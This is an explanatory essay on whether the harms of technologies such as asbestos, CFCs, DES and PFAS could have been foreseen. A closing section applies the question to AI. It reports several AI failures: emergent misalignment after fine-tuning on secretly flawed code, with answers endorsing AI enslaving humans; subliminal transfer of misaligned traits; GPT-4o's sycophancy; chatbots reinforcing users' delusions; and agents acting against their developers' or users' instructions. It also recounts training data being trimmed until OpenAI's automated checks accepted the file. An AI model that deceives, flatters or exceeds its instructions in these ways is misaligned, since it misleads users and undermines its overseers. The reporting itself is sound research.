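Five European countries proposed restricting all PFAS as a group to avoid replacing one with another. They announced their intention in July 2021 and submitted the proposal in 2023. According to Linklaters' *EU universal PFAS restriction process enters its decisive phase*, the European Chemicals Agency's risk committee confirmed in March 2026 that PFAS warrant a restriction as a group. The agency's committee on costs and benefits, which supports a ban with specific exceptions, adopted its final opinion on 19 November. Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction* describes this as the end of almost five and a half years of evaluation.

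The restriction is not yet law. The European Commission must write a proposal, expected in early 2027 according to Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026), and member states will then vote on it. The auditors want a decision in 2027. They also found that the EU has started no other PFAS restrictions since the five countries made their proposal. The attempt to cover all PFAS at once has therefore delayed smaller measures, though some member states have gone ahead with their own.

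*Forever chemicals to cost Europe half a trillion euros by 2050* (Weizman, 2026) reports a Commission estimate that PFAS pollution and its health effects will cost Europe at least €440 billion by mid-century. A ban would not save all of that, because the PFAS already released will remain, and it would also remove some useful products. A study for the European Parliament's industry committee found that replacing the PFAS used in aerospace, defence, green energy and semiconductors is often not technically feasible. According to the compliance-data company CDX, the study recommended permanent exceptions for critical sectors and leaving fluorinated gases, including refrigerants, out of the ban.

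The campaign group ChemSec disagrees about refrigerants. ChemSec's *The PFAS shock marks the beginning of the end for forever chemicals* calls exceptions a "necessary evil" and says that natural alternatives for heating and cooling are widely available. These include ammonia, which is poisonous, and propane, which is flammable. CFCs removed such dangers from kitchens in the 1930s, and engineers would have to manage them again, but they are well understood, and neither gas lasts long in the air.

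## Were the harms unforeseeable? Hindsight and the choice of cases

Knowing that a disaster happened makes the early signs look clearer than they were, so critics may blame officials for missing a warning that hardly anyone would have noticed at the time. People can also mistake a foreseeable harm for an unforeseeable one, and the maker of a harmful product gains when they do. In an American negligence case, for example, the court is supposed to judge a company by what it knew or should have known before the injury.

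### What knowing the outcome does to judgement

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, described three experiments with Israeli students. In the first, students read a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, with four possible outcomes. Fischhoff did not tell one group how the event ended. He told each of four other groups that a different outcome had occurred, so three of these groups were told something false. All the students then estimated how probable each outcome had been, given the account.

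Students who didn't know how the war ended gave the British a 34% chance of winning, while those who thought the British had won gave them 57%. Students who thought the Gurkhas had won gave them a 38% chance, compared with 21% among those who didn't know the outcome. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, and in every one the students rated an outcome as more probable if they believed it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

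Fischhoff acknowledged that people may have good reason to revise an estimate when they learn what happened, because the outcome can teach them something about events of that kind. That reason doesn't justify the results of his other two experiments. In one, he asked students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and the average difference was still 9.2 points. In the other, he asked them to guess how students who didn't know the outcome had answered, and the average difference was 8.7 points. A historian has much the same task when judging what an official in 1950 should have thought.

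Knowing the outcome also changed which facts the students considered relevant. According to one sentence in the account, British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who thought the British had won rated that sentence's relevance at 5.8 out of 7, compared with 4.3 among students who were given no outcome. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, writing about the attack on Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." Anyone searching old journals for early warnings faces the same difficulty in judging which facts were relevant.

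Attempts to repeat these experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in a database of replications, lists a successful attempt from 2021 with 890 participants and two failed attempts from 2024 and 2025, both of which also examined depressive symptoms. The bias is probably real, since other researchers have found it in surgeons, nurses and voters, but its size is less certain.

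Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested how hindsight affects judgments of negligence. They showed 76 Stanford students a half-hour presentation about a city with a new drawbridge. Keeping an operator on duty through the winter would cost $100,000 a year and could prevent a flood that would do $1 million of damage, so it was worthwhile if the annual chance of such a flood was more than 10%. Twenty-five students acted as members of a planning committee before the first winter, and 6 of them (24%) chose to hire the operator. The other 51 acted as jurors after the city had decided against an operator and a flood had damaged a bakery. They heard almost the same evidence, and 29 of them (57%) held the city liable.

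About half of the jurors also heard the judge warn them about hindsight and ask them to imagine how events might have turned out differently. The warning made almost no difference. Of the jurors who heard it, 56% held the city liable, compared with 58% of the rest. These students did not deliberate together as real juries do, and a trial may encourage people to assign blame more than a committee meeting does. But the magazine The Jury Expert describes a similar result from a 1999 experiment about a train that spilled toxic chemicals. Only 33% of participants said beforehand that the railway should stop running, while 67% of those who knew about the spill called the company negligent.

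The four dates give some protection against hindsight, which can't change the year a warning was published. Hindsight can still influence which publications a historian calls warnings. The best evidence that people could have foreseen a harm therefore comes from someone who raised the question before the answer was known, as Frances Kelsey did with thalidomide in May 1961. When a company claims that it could not have known, investigators can check its own files, as American courts did with asbestos.

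### The dates side by side

The last column of this table describes what people knew during most of the years before the decisive harm appeared in print.

| Technology and decisive harm | First wide use | First evidence of any harm | Decisive harm first suggested in print | First effective action | State of knowledge beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos: mesothelioma | 1880s–90s | 1898 | 1960, with case reports from 1952 | About 1970 at the earliest | Societal ignorance |
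| Animal remains in feed: vCJD | Early 20th century | 1986 | 1988 | 1988–89, wider ban in 1996 | Ignored warnings, from 1986 |
| PCBs: build-up in wildlife and people | 1929 | 1936 | 1966 | 1972 | Societal ignorance |
| CFCs: loss of ozone | 1930s | 1985 | 1974 | 1987, partial bans from 1977 | Societal ignorance |
| DDT: reproductive failure in predators | 1943–45 | 1945–46 | 1955–58 | About 1970 | Institutional ignorance of the build-up, societal ignorance of the effect on eggs |
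| DES: cancer in daughters | 1947–48 | 1938 | 1971 | 1971 | Societal ignorance |
| Thalidomide: birth defects | 1957 | 1959–60 | 1961 | 1961 | Institutional ignorance |
| TBT: imposex in snails | Early 1970s | 1970 | 1981 | 1982 for small boats, 2008 for ships | Societal ignorance |

The entry for animal feed starts in 1986 because nobody could have warned about catching BSE before vets had identified it.

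In every case except DDT, the time from first use to the first published suggestion of the decisive harm was longer than the time from that suggestion to effective action. The two periods were about 44 and 13 years for CFCs, and 37 and 6 for PCBs. This pattern does not by itself show that ignorance caused more delay than inaction, because it follows partly from how the decisive harm is defined. That harm is often the one that ended the technology's use, so action tends to follow soon after its discovery.

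Governments look much slower if we count from the first evidence of any harm. On that basis, effective action took about 72 years for asbestos, 36 for PCBs, 33 for DES and 25 for DDT. Governments were also slow to act on some published warnings about the decisive harm, taking 27 years, for example, to ban TBT on ships worldwide.

### How the sorting changes with the standard of knowledge

The table lists five decisive harms as cases of societal ignorance, but a single forgotten paper could cast doubt on any of these classifications. If every publication that contains a relevant fact counts as knowledge, Weigert's 1907 experiment with ozone and chlorine makes CFCs a case of institutional ignorance from the start, and the 1938–39 animal studies on DES and other oestrogens do the same for DES.

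PCBs are harder to classify. The 1945 finding that dogs store DDT in their fat might have alerted the makers of PCBs, which are also fat-soluble and chlorinated. Asbestos would stay in the same category, because the earliest mesotheliomas linked to it date from the 1940s, half a century after it came into wide use. TBT would also stay there.

This standard is too demanding for the people who had to decide. Weigert's experiment is easy to pick out now because historians know which reaction mattered. In 1930 it was one of a great many results, and it gave no indication of where leaked CFCs went.

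But a company can make almost any harm look unforeseeable by describing it precisely enough. Nobody predicted that DES would cause vaginal cancer, but Laplan had warned of latent harm to the reproductive system. Nor did anyone predict that a sedative would cause babies to be born with shortened limbs, though doctors had already seen another drug deform fetuses. A description as vague as "chemicals can be dangerous" has the opposite problem, because it makes every harm look foreseeable.

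A fairer test is whether the information available at the time was specific enough to justify a particular step. Laplan's warning was specific enough, at least after the Chicago trial of 1953, but Weigert's result gave nobody a reason to stop filling refrigerators with CFCs.

### What the cases can't show about warnings

A **false negative** is a harmful thing that people treated as safe, and a **false positive** is a harmless thing that they restricted as dangerous. All fourteen cases in the 2001 report are false negatives. The European Environment Agency also wanted examples of false positives and invited industry representatives to submit some, but its editors found none suitable. Candidates included the ban on dumping sewage sludge in the North Sea and the millennium bug, a fault that people feared would make computers fail in the year 2000.

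R. L. Maynard, who reviewed the European Environment Agency's first volume, praised the accounts as useful and in places invaluable. Maynard agreed that in some cases officials should have taken more notice of the warnings, but found the picture "a little less clear" in others.

Because the editors chose technologies that had proved harmful, their cases can show how often a harm had an early warning, but not how often an early warning was right. Suppose there are 1,000 new technologies, of which 20 are harmful, and people issue warnings about some of each kind:

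| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless | 196 | 784 | 980 |
| Total | 214 | 786 | 1,000 |

A researcher who studies only the 20 harmful technologies will correctly find that 90% of them had a warning, but will miss that only 18 of all 214 warnings, or about 8%, were right. If people had warned about 18 of the harmless technologies instead of 196, half of all warnings would have been right, and the 20 case histories would be the same.

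An 8% chance of harm can still justify action. In this example, a technology with a warning is about 33 times as likely to be harmful as one without. If restricting a technology costs the same whether or not it is harmful, and prevents all the damage when it is, then acting on every warning is worthwhile as long as the average damage from a harmful technology is more than about twelve times the cost of restricting one (214 ÷ 18). The decision therefore depends on both the size of the damage and the share of warnings that are correct. The "Late lessons" cases give some indication of the damage that can follow a neglected warning, but they can't be used to tell whether the share of correct warnings is 8% or 50%.

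In *True Warnings and False Alarms*, the sociologist Allan Mazur tried to measure that share. He took 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971, collected by an earlier researcher, Edward Lawless, and judged them using what had been learned in the generation since. He found that 18 of the warnings (58%) were valid and 13 were not. Warnings from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were right more often than those from a government official or a campaign group. The amount of news coverage a warning received was unrelated to whether it was right.

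Mazur's figure is more useful than anything in the case histories because the list behind it included false alarms. But the list has only 31 warnings, so sampling error alone means the true share could be anywhere from about 40% to 75%. It also includes only warnings that caused a public controversy, and these may have had better evidence behind them than warnings nobody heard about. Resources for the Future's *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?* lists asbestos, DDT and thalidomide among Mazur's cases, so they overlap with those in the table of dates.

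### The search for false positives

The agency's second volume returned to the missing false positives in Hansen and Tickner's chapter, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. They searched the literature, interviewed experts in universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and collected 88 cases that somebody had called over-regulation. They then consulted reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization or, where there were none, national reviews and journal articles.

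To count as a false positive, a case had to meet two conditions. Regulators had to have taken measures against the suspected risk, and later evidence had to show with "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk did not exist. Hansen and Tickner put the 88 cases into six groups:

| Group | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| Evidence disputed or incomplete ("the jury is still out") | 32 |
| Real risk | 28 |
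| Alarm that regulators never acted on | 11 |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 |
| False positive | 4 |

They accepted only four cases as false positives:

- In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it expected a plant disease, southern corn leaf blight, to destroy much of the crop. The damage was much smaller than the year before.
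- In 1976 the American government began vaccinating the whole population against swine flu after an outbreak among soldiers at a base in New Jersey. About 40 million people were vaccinated, but the epidemic never came.
- In 1977 the United States required a cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin, which causes bladder cancer in rats but apparently not in people.
- From the late 1960s the Food and Drug Administration held back approval for irradiating food to kill germs, although reviews later found irradiated food safe to eat.

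Tests on rats gave a false alarm about the sweetener saccharin and false reassurance about the sedative thalidomide. The first two cases are odd examples of over-regulation, because the government didn't restrict a product in either. The swine flu programme also did harm. Vaccinated people had a higher rate of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, which led officials to suspend the vaccinations. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic, but the committee never properly discussed the idea.

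Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between" and that fear of them is misplaced. Their study does show that some lists of supposed false alarms were poor, because critics had included damage to the ozone layer, PCBs and the health risks of second-hand smoke. One of the main sources was the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*, whose stated scope included some small but real risks as well as imaginary ones.

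### Objections to the count

The strict definition of a false positive makes a low count likely, because it is very hard to prove that something is harmless. Hansen and Tickner note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had put only one substance in its category for agents that probably don't cause cancer in people. A harmless product can therefore stay in the "jury is still out" group indefinitely. If every case in that group turned out to involve an unnecessary restriction, there would be 36 false positives instead of four. That is an upper limit, because regulators had not acted in all of those cases.

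The definition also leaves out excessive action against a real but small risk. Hansen and Tickner count acid rain as a real risk because it had damaged certain sensitive forests in the eastern United States, although most American forests were not then known to be affected. That damage is evidence against the claim that there was no problem, but not against the claim that the controls cost more than they were worth.

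*Regulatory False Positives* (Cox, 2007) criticises the original version of the study, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). Cox welcomed the idea of counting false positives but objected that the study classified some risks as real on weak evidence, such as a statistical association that might not be causal or a regulator's deliberately pessimistic assumption. By such criteria a risk that doesn't exist can count as real, which might explain why the study found so few false positives.

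Hansen and Tickner replied in the 2013 chapter that any such sorting is partly subjective and that other researchers might reach a different number. They said they had made their method as transparent as possible so that others could repeat it, and that the large number of cases made them confident of the main result. This is a reasonable answer to doubts about individual cases, but it is weaker against Cox's objection, because an error in the criteria would affect many cases in the same direction.

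The Scientific Alliance, a group critical of the precautionary principle, also attacked the definition in an article on the Cambridge Network website. The group called the second volume "highly political", quoting a preface that condemns inequality and the "adulation of wealth". It also argued that some responses to real hazards had gone too far, such as a complete ban on asbestos that obliges householders to treat old ceiling coatings with very little asbestos in them as hazardous waste. But it wrongly complained that Hansen and Tickner had left open whether the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. They had listed the claim as an alarm that regulators never acted on, and reported that large studies found no link. However, a count of mistaken regulations leaves out the damage done by the fall in vaccination.

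Hansen and Tickner also suggest that false positives do less lasting harm than false negatives because regulators can correct them quickly. But in one of their own examples, the Food and Drug Administration withdrew permission for irradiated bacon in 1968 and did not allow the irradiation of spices until 1983. Their claim that alternatives reduce the harm from a mistake is better supported, since producers could also make food safer through better hygiene.

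Even a perfect count of the 88 cases would not show that precaution rarely goes wrong. The cases are a collection of complaints, and nobody knows how many precautions, justified or unnecessary, attracted no complaint. Regulators have also usually wanted fairly strong evidence before acting, which keeps false positives rare. Hansen and Tickner mention this as one possible explanation for their result, but it weakens their conclusion, because a government that acted on weaker evidence would produce more false positives. In the invented example, officials who acted on all 214 warnings would restrict 196 harmless technologies.

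### A fair sample of technologies

To avoid these problems, researchers would have to choose technologies before anyone knew how they would turn out. They could take every product introduced in a certain year, or a random sample, and record every published warning about each one, using a definition of "warning" fixed in advance. Decades later, other researchers who had not seen the warnings would judge which products had done harm. The results would fill all four cells of the table of warnings, including the one for harmless technologies that nobody warned about.

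No one appears to have measured how often warnings about technologies in general were right. *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues, 2005) compared how cautiously the two regulate risks, not how accurate the warnings were.

Medicines come closest, because governments keep complete lists of the drugs they approve. *How safe are new drugs?* followed all 528 new active substances that Canada approved from 1990 to 2009 and found that 22 (4.2%) were later withdrawn, 19 of them for safety reasons. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* followed all 52 new cancer drugs that the FDA approved by a faster route from 2011 to 2020. The FDA later took safety action on 36 (69%), usually by adding a warning, but only two were withdrawn for safety reasons.

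These figures include the drugs that caused no trouble, which the "Late lessons" volumes leave out. But they count official decisions, not early warnings, so they can't show how many warnings were false. They also miss any harm that nobody has noticed yet. A survey of this kind in 1965, for example, would have listed DES among the drugs still in use.

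## Unexpected effects of AI systems, 2020 to 2026

Large language models are programs trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. OpenAI introduced GPT-3, an early example, in 2020 and the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Researchers and users have since reported several effects that the developers did not intend. Some surprised almost everyone, while others had been described in print years or decades earlier.

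### Emergent misalignment

Developers can adapt a finished model by **fine-tuning** it, which means training it further on a small set of examples. In late 2024, Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a research nonprofit, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw.

A fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *Misaligned LLMs may spread bad behaviour across tasks* (2026). It also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. When researchers asked for its philosophical thoughts, it wrote that AI should enslave humans. In response to a complaint about a husband, it suggested muffins laced with antifreeze. The researchers called this **emergent misalignment**, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with human values or intentions.

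The model gave misaligned answers to eight selected questions about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports a rate of 5.9% on a larger set of questions. The lower figure better indicates how common the effect was, because the researchers had picked the eight questions for their interesting answers.

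Fine-tuning on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class, caused almost no such misalignment. The misalignment therefore seems to come from examples in which the assistant inserts flaws without telling the user, rather than from flawed code itself.

### Whether anyone had predicted it

Betley's team was studying whether models can describe their own learned behaviour. In *Finding Emergent Misalignment*, Betley recounts how easily the team could have missed the effect. OpenAI's automatic checks rejected the training file, so he removed the most suspicious examples until it passed. The effect is very weak with 2,000 examples, so a slightly stricter check would probably have hidden it by making him remove more. He then asked the model how well it agreed with human values, though he doesn't know why he asked, and its low score made the team curious.

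The first clearly misaligned answer came in response to a question about humans and AI. The published version of that question produces such an answer only about 5% of the time, so someone who asked it ten times would have about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of never seeing one. Owain Evans, who leads Truthful AI, said on the podcast AXRP (2025) that no theory had led his team to look for the effect.

Before publishing, the team showed researchers who did not know the results a long list of possible findings and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the actual findings as highly surprising. This is unusually good evidence that they had not expected them, because hindsight could not affect their answers. In *On Emergent Misalignment*, the blogger thezvi describes how people online afterwards called the result obvious. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for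 many years, wrote that he "wouldn't have called this outcome".

The nearest earlier idea was the "Waluigi effect". A blogger proposed in 2023 that training a model to behave well makes it easier to bring out an opposite, badly behaved character. That gave nobody a specific reason to question a model about slavery after training it on faulty code, so the ignorance was still societal.

### How general and how lasting it is

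In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect by fine-tuning models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They compared the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning and found a component, which they called a "toxic persona", that was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in fine-tuned models.

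The effect is less general than the first reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o, but it appeared consistently in only two of twelve open models, whose weights anyone can download. Both were very large. In five of the seven training runs that produced misalignment, stopping early avoided it and kept at least 90% of the coding skill. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found no clear relationship between model size and the effect among eight open models, so it is still unclear how much size matters.

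Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples were enough to remove the misalignment caused by insecure code. Later results give reason to doubt this kind of fix. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to correct its models almost at once, largely because the examples differed in length. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers gave a misaligned GPT-4o 10,000 examples of good behaviour. It then passed the standard test, but still gave misaligned answers to two of the eight questions when the prompt resembled the original coding examples.

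Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the effect is predictable. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each of 822 test questions lay from the training examples in the model's internal representation. After fine-tuning, the model's answers to more distant questions were less malicious, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. This could help a developer who already suspects the problem, but it does not show that people could have foreseen it in 2024, because nobody then had a reason to score the answers for malice.

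### Subliminal learning

Developers often train a cheaper "student" model to imitate the output of a "teacher" model, a process called **distillation**. In July 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can acquire its teacher's traits even when the training data contain no references to them, an effect they called **subliminal learning**.

Researchers instructed GPT-4.1 (the "teacher") to favour a particular animal or tree and had it generate sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned another copy of GPT-4.1 (the "student") on those numbers alone. The student named the teacher's favourite more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% when the teacher had no favourite, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). A student trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher produced harmful answers, even though the researchers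 had removed numbers with bad associations.

Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspected that some meaningful references had survived the filtering. Cloud told Scientific American that even the model that generated the numbers did no better than chance at identifying which ones went with a trait.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation. A model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations. The effect of an instruction such as "You love cats" is close to adding one fixed list, v, to them:

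v = average activations with the instruction − average activations with a neutral instruction

Adding v to the teacher model's activations makes it favour cats, but also slightly changes which numbers it generates. A student model that learns to imitate those numbers acquires a similar v, and so favours cats too. Removing v from the teacher's activations prevented almost all of the preference from passing to the student. Different models represent cats differently, which would explain why the transfer usually fails between them.

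Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that subliminal learning is fragile. LoRA is a fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original model unchanged. Subliminal learning disappeared when they retrained the whole model instead. It also depended on the wording around the question. One student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers under the opening instructions used in training, but in only 13% without them, compared with 9% for the original model. These results may not apply fully to GPT-4.1, because they come from open models and OpenAI has not published its fine-tuning method.

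Other researchers have found the effect in new settings. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites evidence that traits can pass between different models if the training questions cover a broad enough range. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that traits passed through the scores one model gave another's answers, though only in some of its 48 experiments. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports a way to identify an acquired trait from the changes in the student, without seeing the training data, which could help a developer who has no access to the teacher.

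Subliminal learning also had a precursor. In 2015 Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues showed that a student network could learn to recognise a handwritten 3 without seeing one, from a teacher's detailed responses to other digits. A teacher's output can therefore carry more information than it appears to. But nobody seems to have suggested that a preference or malicious behaviour could pass through filtered numbers, so this was societal ignorance.

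### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April the company saw that something was wrong, and it began withdrawing the update the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

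OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains models by scoring their answers on several measures, called reward signals, and making high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

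Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9 (the figures are invented). If approval counts for a share w of the total, then

honest answer = 8 − 4w

flattering answer = 6 + 3w

The flattering answer scores higher once w exceeds 2/7, or about 29%. A developer who raised w from 25% to 30% would see only a small change in the scores, but training would start to favour flattery.

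OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Their approval was weak evidence that the model wasn't flattering them, since people often enjoy flattery. None of the company's pre-release tests checked for sycophancy. Some of its expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but managers released the update because of the positive trial results.

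OpenAI ignored a warning about GPT-4o. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in the model for some time, and its published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy. Researchers at Anthropic, another AI company, had described the problem in language models in 2022. The testers' complaint was less specific, mostly about tone and style, but it concerned the model at issue and came early enough to act on. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release.

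### Delusions and dependence

Some people have developed delusions during long conversations with chatbots, and others have become emotionally dependent on chatbots. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient who turned to a chatbot to make sense of his psychedelic experiences. The chatbot presented his symptoms as part of a spiritual awakening, and this idea became a considerable part of his delusions.

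Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, suggest that a chatbot's flattery and false statements can act on a person's existing vulnerability. Some experimental evidence supports the part about the chatbot's behavior. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes a study in which researchers simulated users with increasingly delusional thoughts. The chatbots reinforced those thoughts to varying degrees, especially when the users expressed them subtly. The other six articles on psychosis in the review were conceptual.

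Case reports cannot show how often chatbots cause psychosis, or whether they do. A typical estimate is that 25 people in 100,000 develop a psychotic illness each year. At that rate, about 125,000 of ChatGPT's 500 million users would become ill each year even if the chatbot had no effect, and many of them would probably talk to it while becoming ill. Delusions have also long involved new technology. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* mentions patients who believed their smartphones were reading their thoughts. Unlike earlier devices, a chatbot replies and can agree. For this reason, *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”* describes it as a distinctive influence, but does not claim that it causes illness.

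The evidence on dependence is also thin. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* lists emotional dependency and excessive reliance among the reported effects, but some of its numbered "cases" are commentaries or reviews rather than patients.

People had warned of both effects. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' statements into questions. His secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. Ten years later he wrote that brief contact with such a program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". He meant that they believed the program understood them, not that they had a psychotic illness.

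The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard gave a more specific warning in August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT's release. He suggested in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* that chatbots might fuel delusions in people prone to psychosis, because users feel they are talking to a real person while knowing they aren't. Press reports of such cases became common in 2025.

Ignorance about delusions looks institutional, since a psychiatrist had published a warning about them and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the warning influenced its release tests. Dependence is closer to an ignored warning, because OpenAI already had researchers studying emotional reliance but had not included their work in its pre-release checks. The company also admitted that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus.

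### Agents that went beyond their instructions

An AI **agent** is a model that can take actions, such as running programs or using websites, as well as write replies. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six incidents in which its agents had acted against their developers' or users' intentions. These were its first reports under a new disclosure framework, according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026). *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) adds that the company was introducing a new process for reporting safety problems internally.

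OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity" by 26 September (TechSpot, *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings*, 2026). In October it disclosed four more incidents, involving financial, medical and government data. The company rated two of them critical but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened (Forlini, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026).

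Researchers had predicted this general kind of failure long before. In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that systems pursuing almost any goal would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues described how a system might cause harmful side effects or exploit loopholes in its objective. By 2026 the feared behaviours were so familiar that Schreiber and Goldstein could take their test categories, including deception and power seeking, from thirteen earlier works.

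The incidents fit best under ignored warnings, although "ignored" is slightly too strong, because the warnings had led to a field of research. Companies still deployed agents before anyone had a reliable way to prevent such behaviour.

### How long detection took

| Effect | In use from | First published statement that it was possible | Time from release to detection | State of knowledge beforehand |
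|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | August 2023, when OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo | February 2025 | Over a year | Societal ignorance |
| Subliminal learning | About 2023, when training on other models' text became common | July 2025 | About two years | Societal ignorance |
| Flattery in the GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | 2022 | Three days | Ignored warnings |
| Delusions linked to chatbots | November 2022 | 2023, with a broader warning in 1976 | About two and a half years, to widespread reports | Institutional ignorance |
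| Emotional dependence on chatbots | November 2022 | 1976 | No clear date | Ignored warnings |
| Agents acting against instructions | Various dates | 2008 | Up to several months after an incident | Ignored warnings |

The starting dates for the first two rows are approximate. Betley's team found emergent misalignment in GPT-4o and, at a lower rate, in GPT-3.5 Turbo, so a customer could have caused it by accident in 2023.

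People detected flattery fastest because any user could see it in an ordinary conversation. A user of a fine-tuned coding model would probably never ask it who should rule the world, and nobody reading a list of numbers could see a preference for owls. In both cases, someone had to run an experiment with no obvious purpose. Families and doctors could see delusions, but each saw only one case, and few would have had a reason at first to ask about a chatbot.

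## Is ignorance about AI like ignorance about chemicals and diseases?

People who draw lessons for AI from asbestos, CFCs or DES usually reason in three steps:

1. Experts who appraised those products missed important effects, because nobody had put the effects on the list of things to check.
2. AI is also new, complicated and in wide use.
3. So the people who appraise AI will probably miss important effects too.

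The conclusion has already come true in a small way, since nobody had predicted emergent misalignment or subliminal learning. But the argument doesn't show how serious the missed effects will be. The "Late lessons" editors chose technologies that had done great harm, so their cases can't show what share of surprises are serious. The survey of new cancer drugs is a better guide. It found that problems often emerged after approval but rarely forced a drug off the market. Nobody knows whether AI will follow the same pattern.

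Surprises can also be good. In 1964 Jacob Sheskin, a doctor in Jerusalem, gave thalidomide to leprosy patients as a sedative and found that it relieved a painful complication of the disease. Doctors now also use it to treat a cancer of the bone marrow. AI has had welcome surprises too, such as the unexpectedly fast progress in translation and in image and speech recognition that Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) mention in *Artificial Canaries*.

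Even if good and bad surprises were equally likely and equally large, they would not simply cancel out, because people can keep using a product after a good surprise and stop after a bad one. Take a product that people would use for ten years, with a hidden effect worth €1 million a year that is as likely to be a gain as a loss (the figures are invented). A gain lasts all ten years, while a loss lasts d years, until someone discovers it and ends it. In millions of euros,

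expected value of the surprise = ½ × 10 − ½ × d

If the harm lasts one year, the result is +4.5. If it lasts the full ten years because nobody can end it, the result is zero. If it lasts thirty years, as harm from a chemical might when the chemical stays in the environment after sales stop, the result is −10. Ignorance alone is therefore a weak reason to reject a technology, but a strong reason to look for harm early and to keep the ability to end it.

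### What AI has in common with the earlier cases

Hundreds of millions of people were using AI before anyone could have studied its long-term effects. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence for governments in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with advice from experts nominated by more than thirty countries and international bodies. They report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. Tens of millions use companion apps, in which a chatbot plays a friend or partner, but hardly any research has followed heavy users over time.

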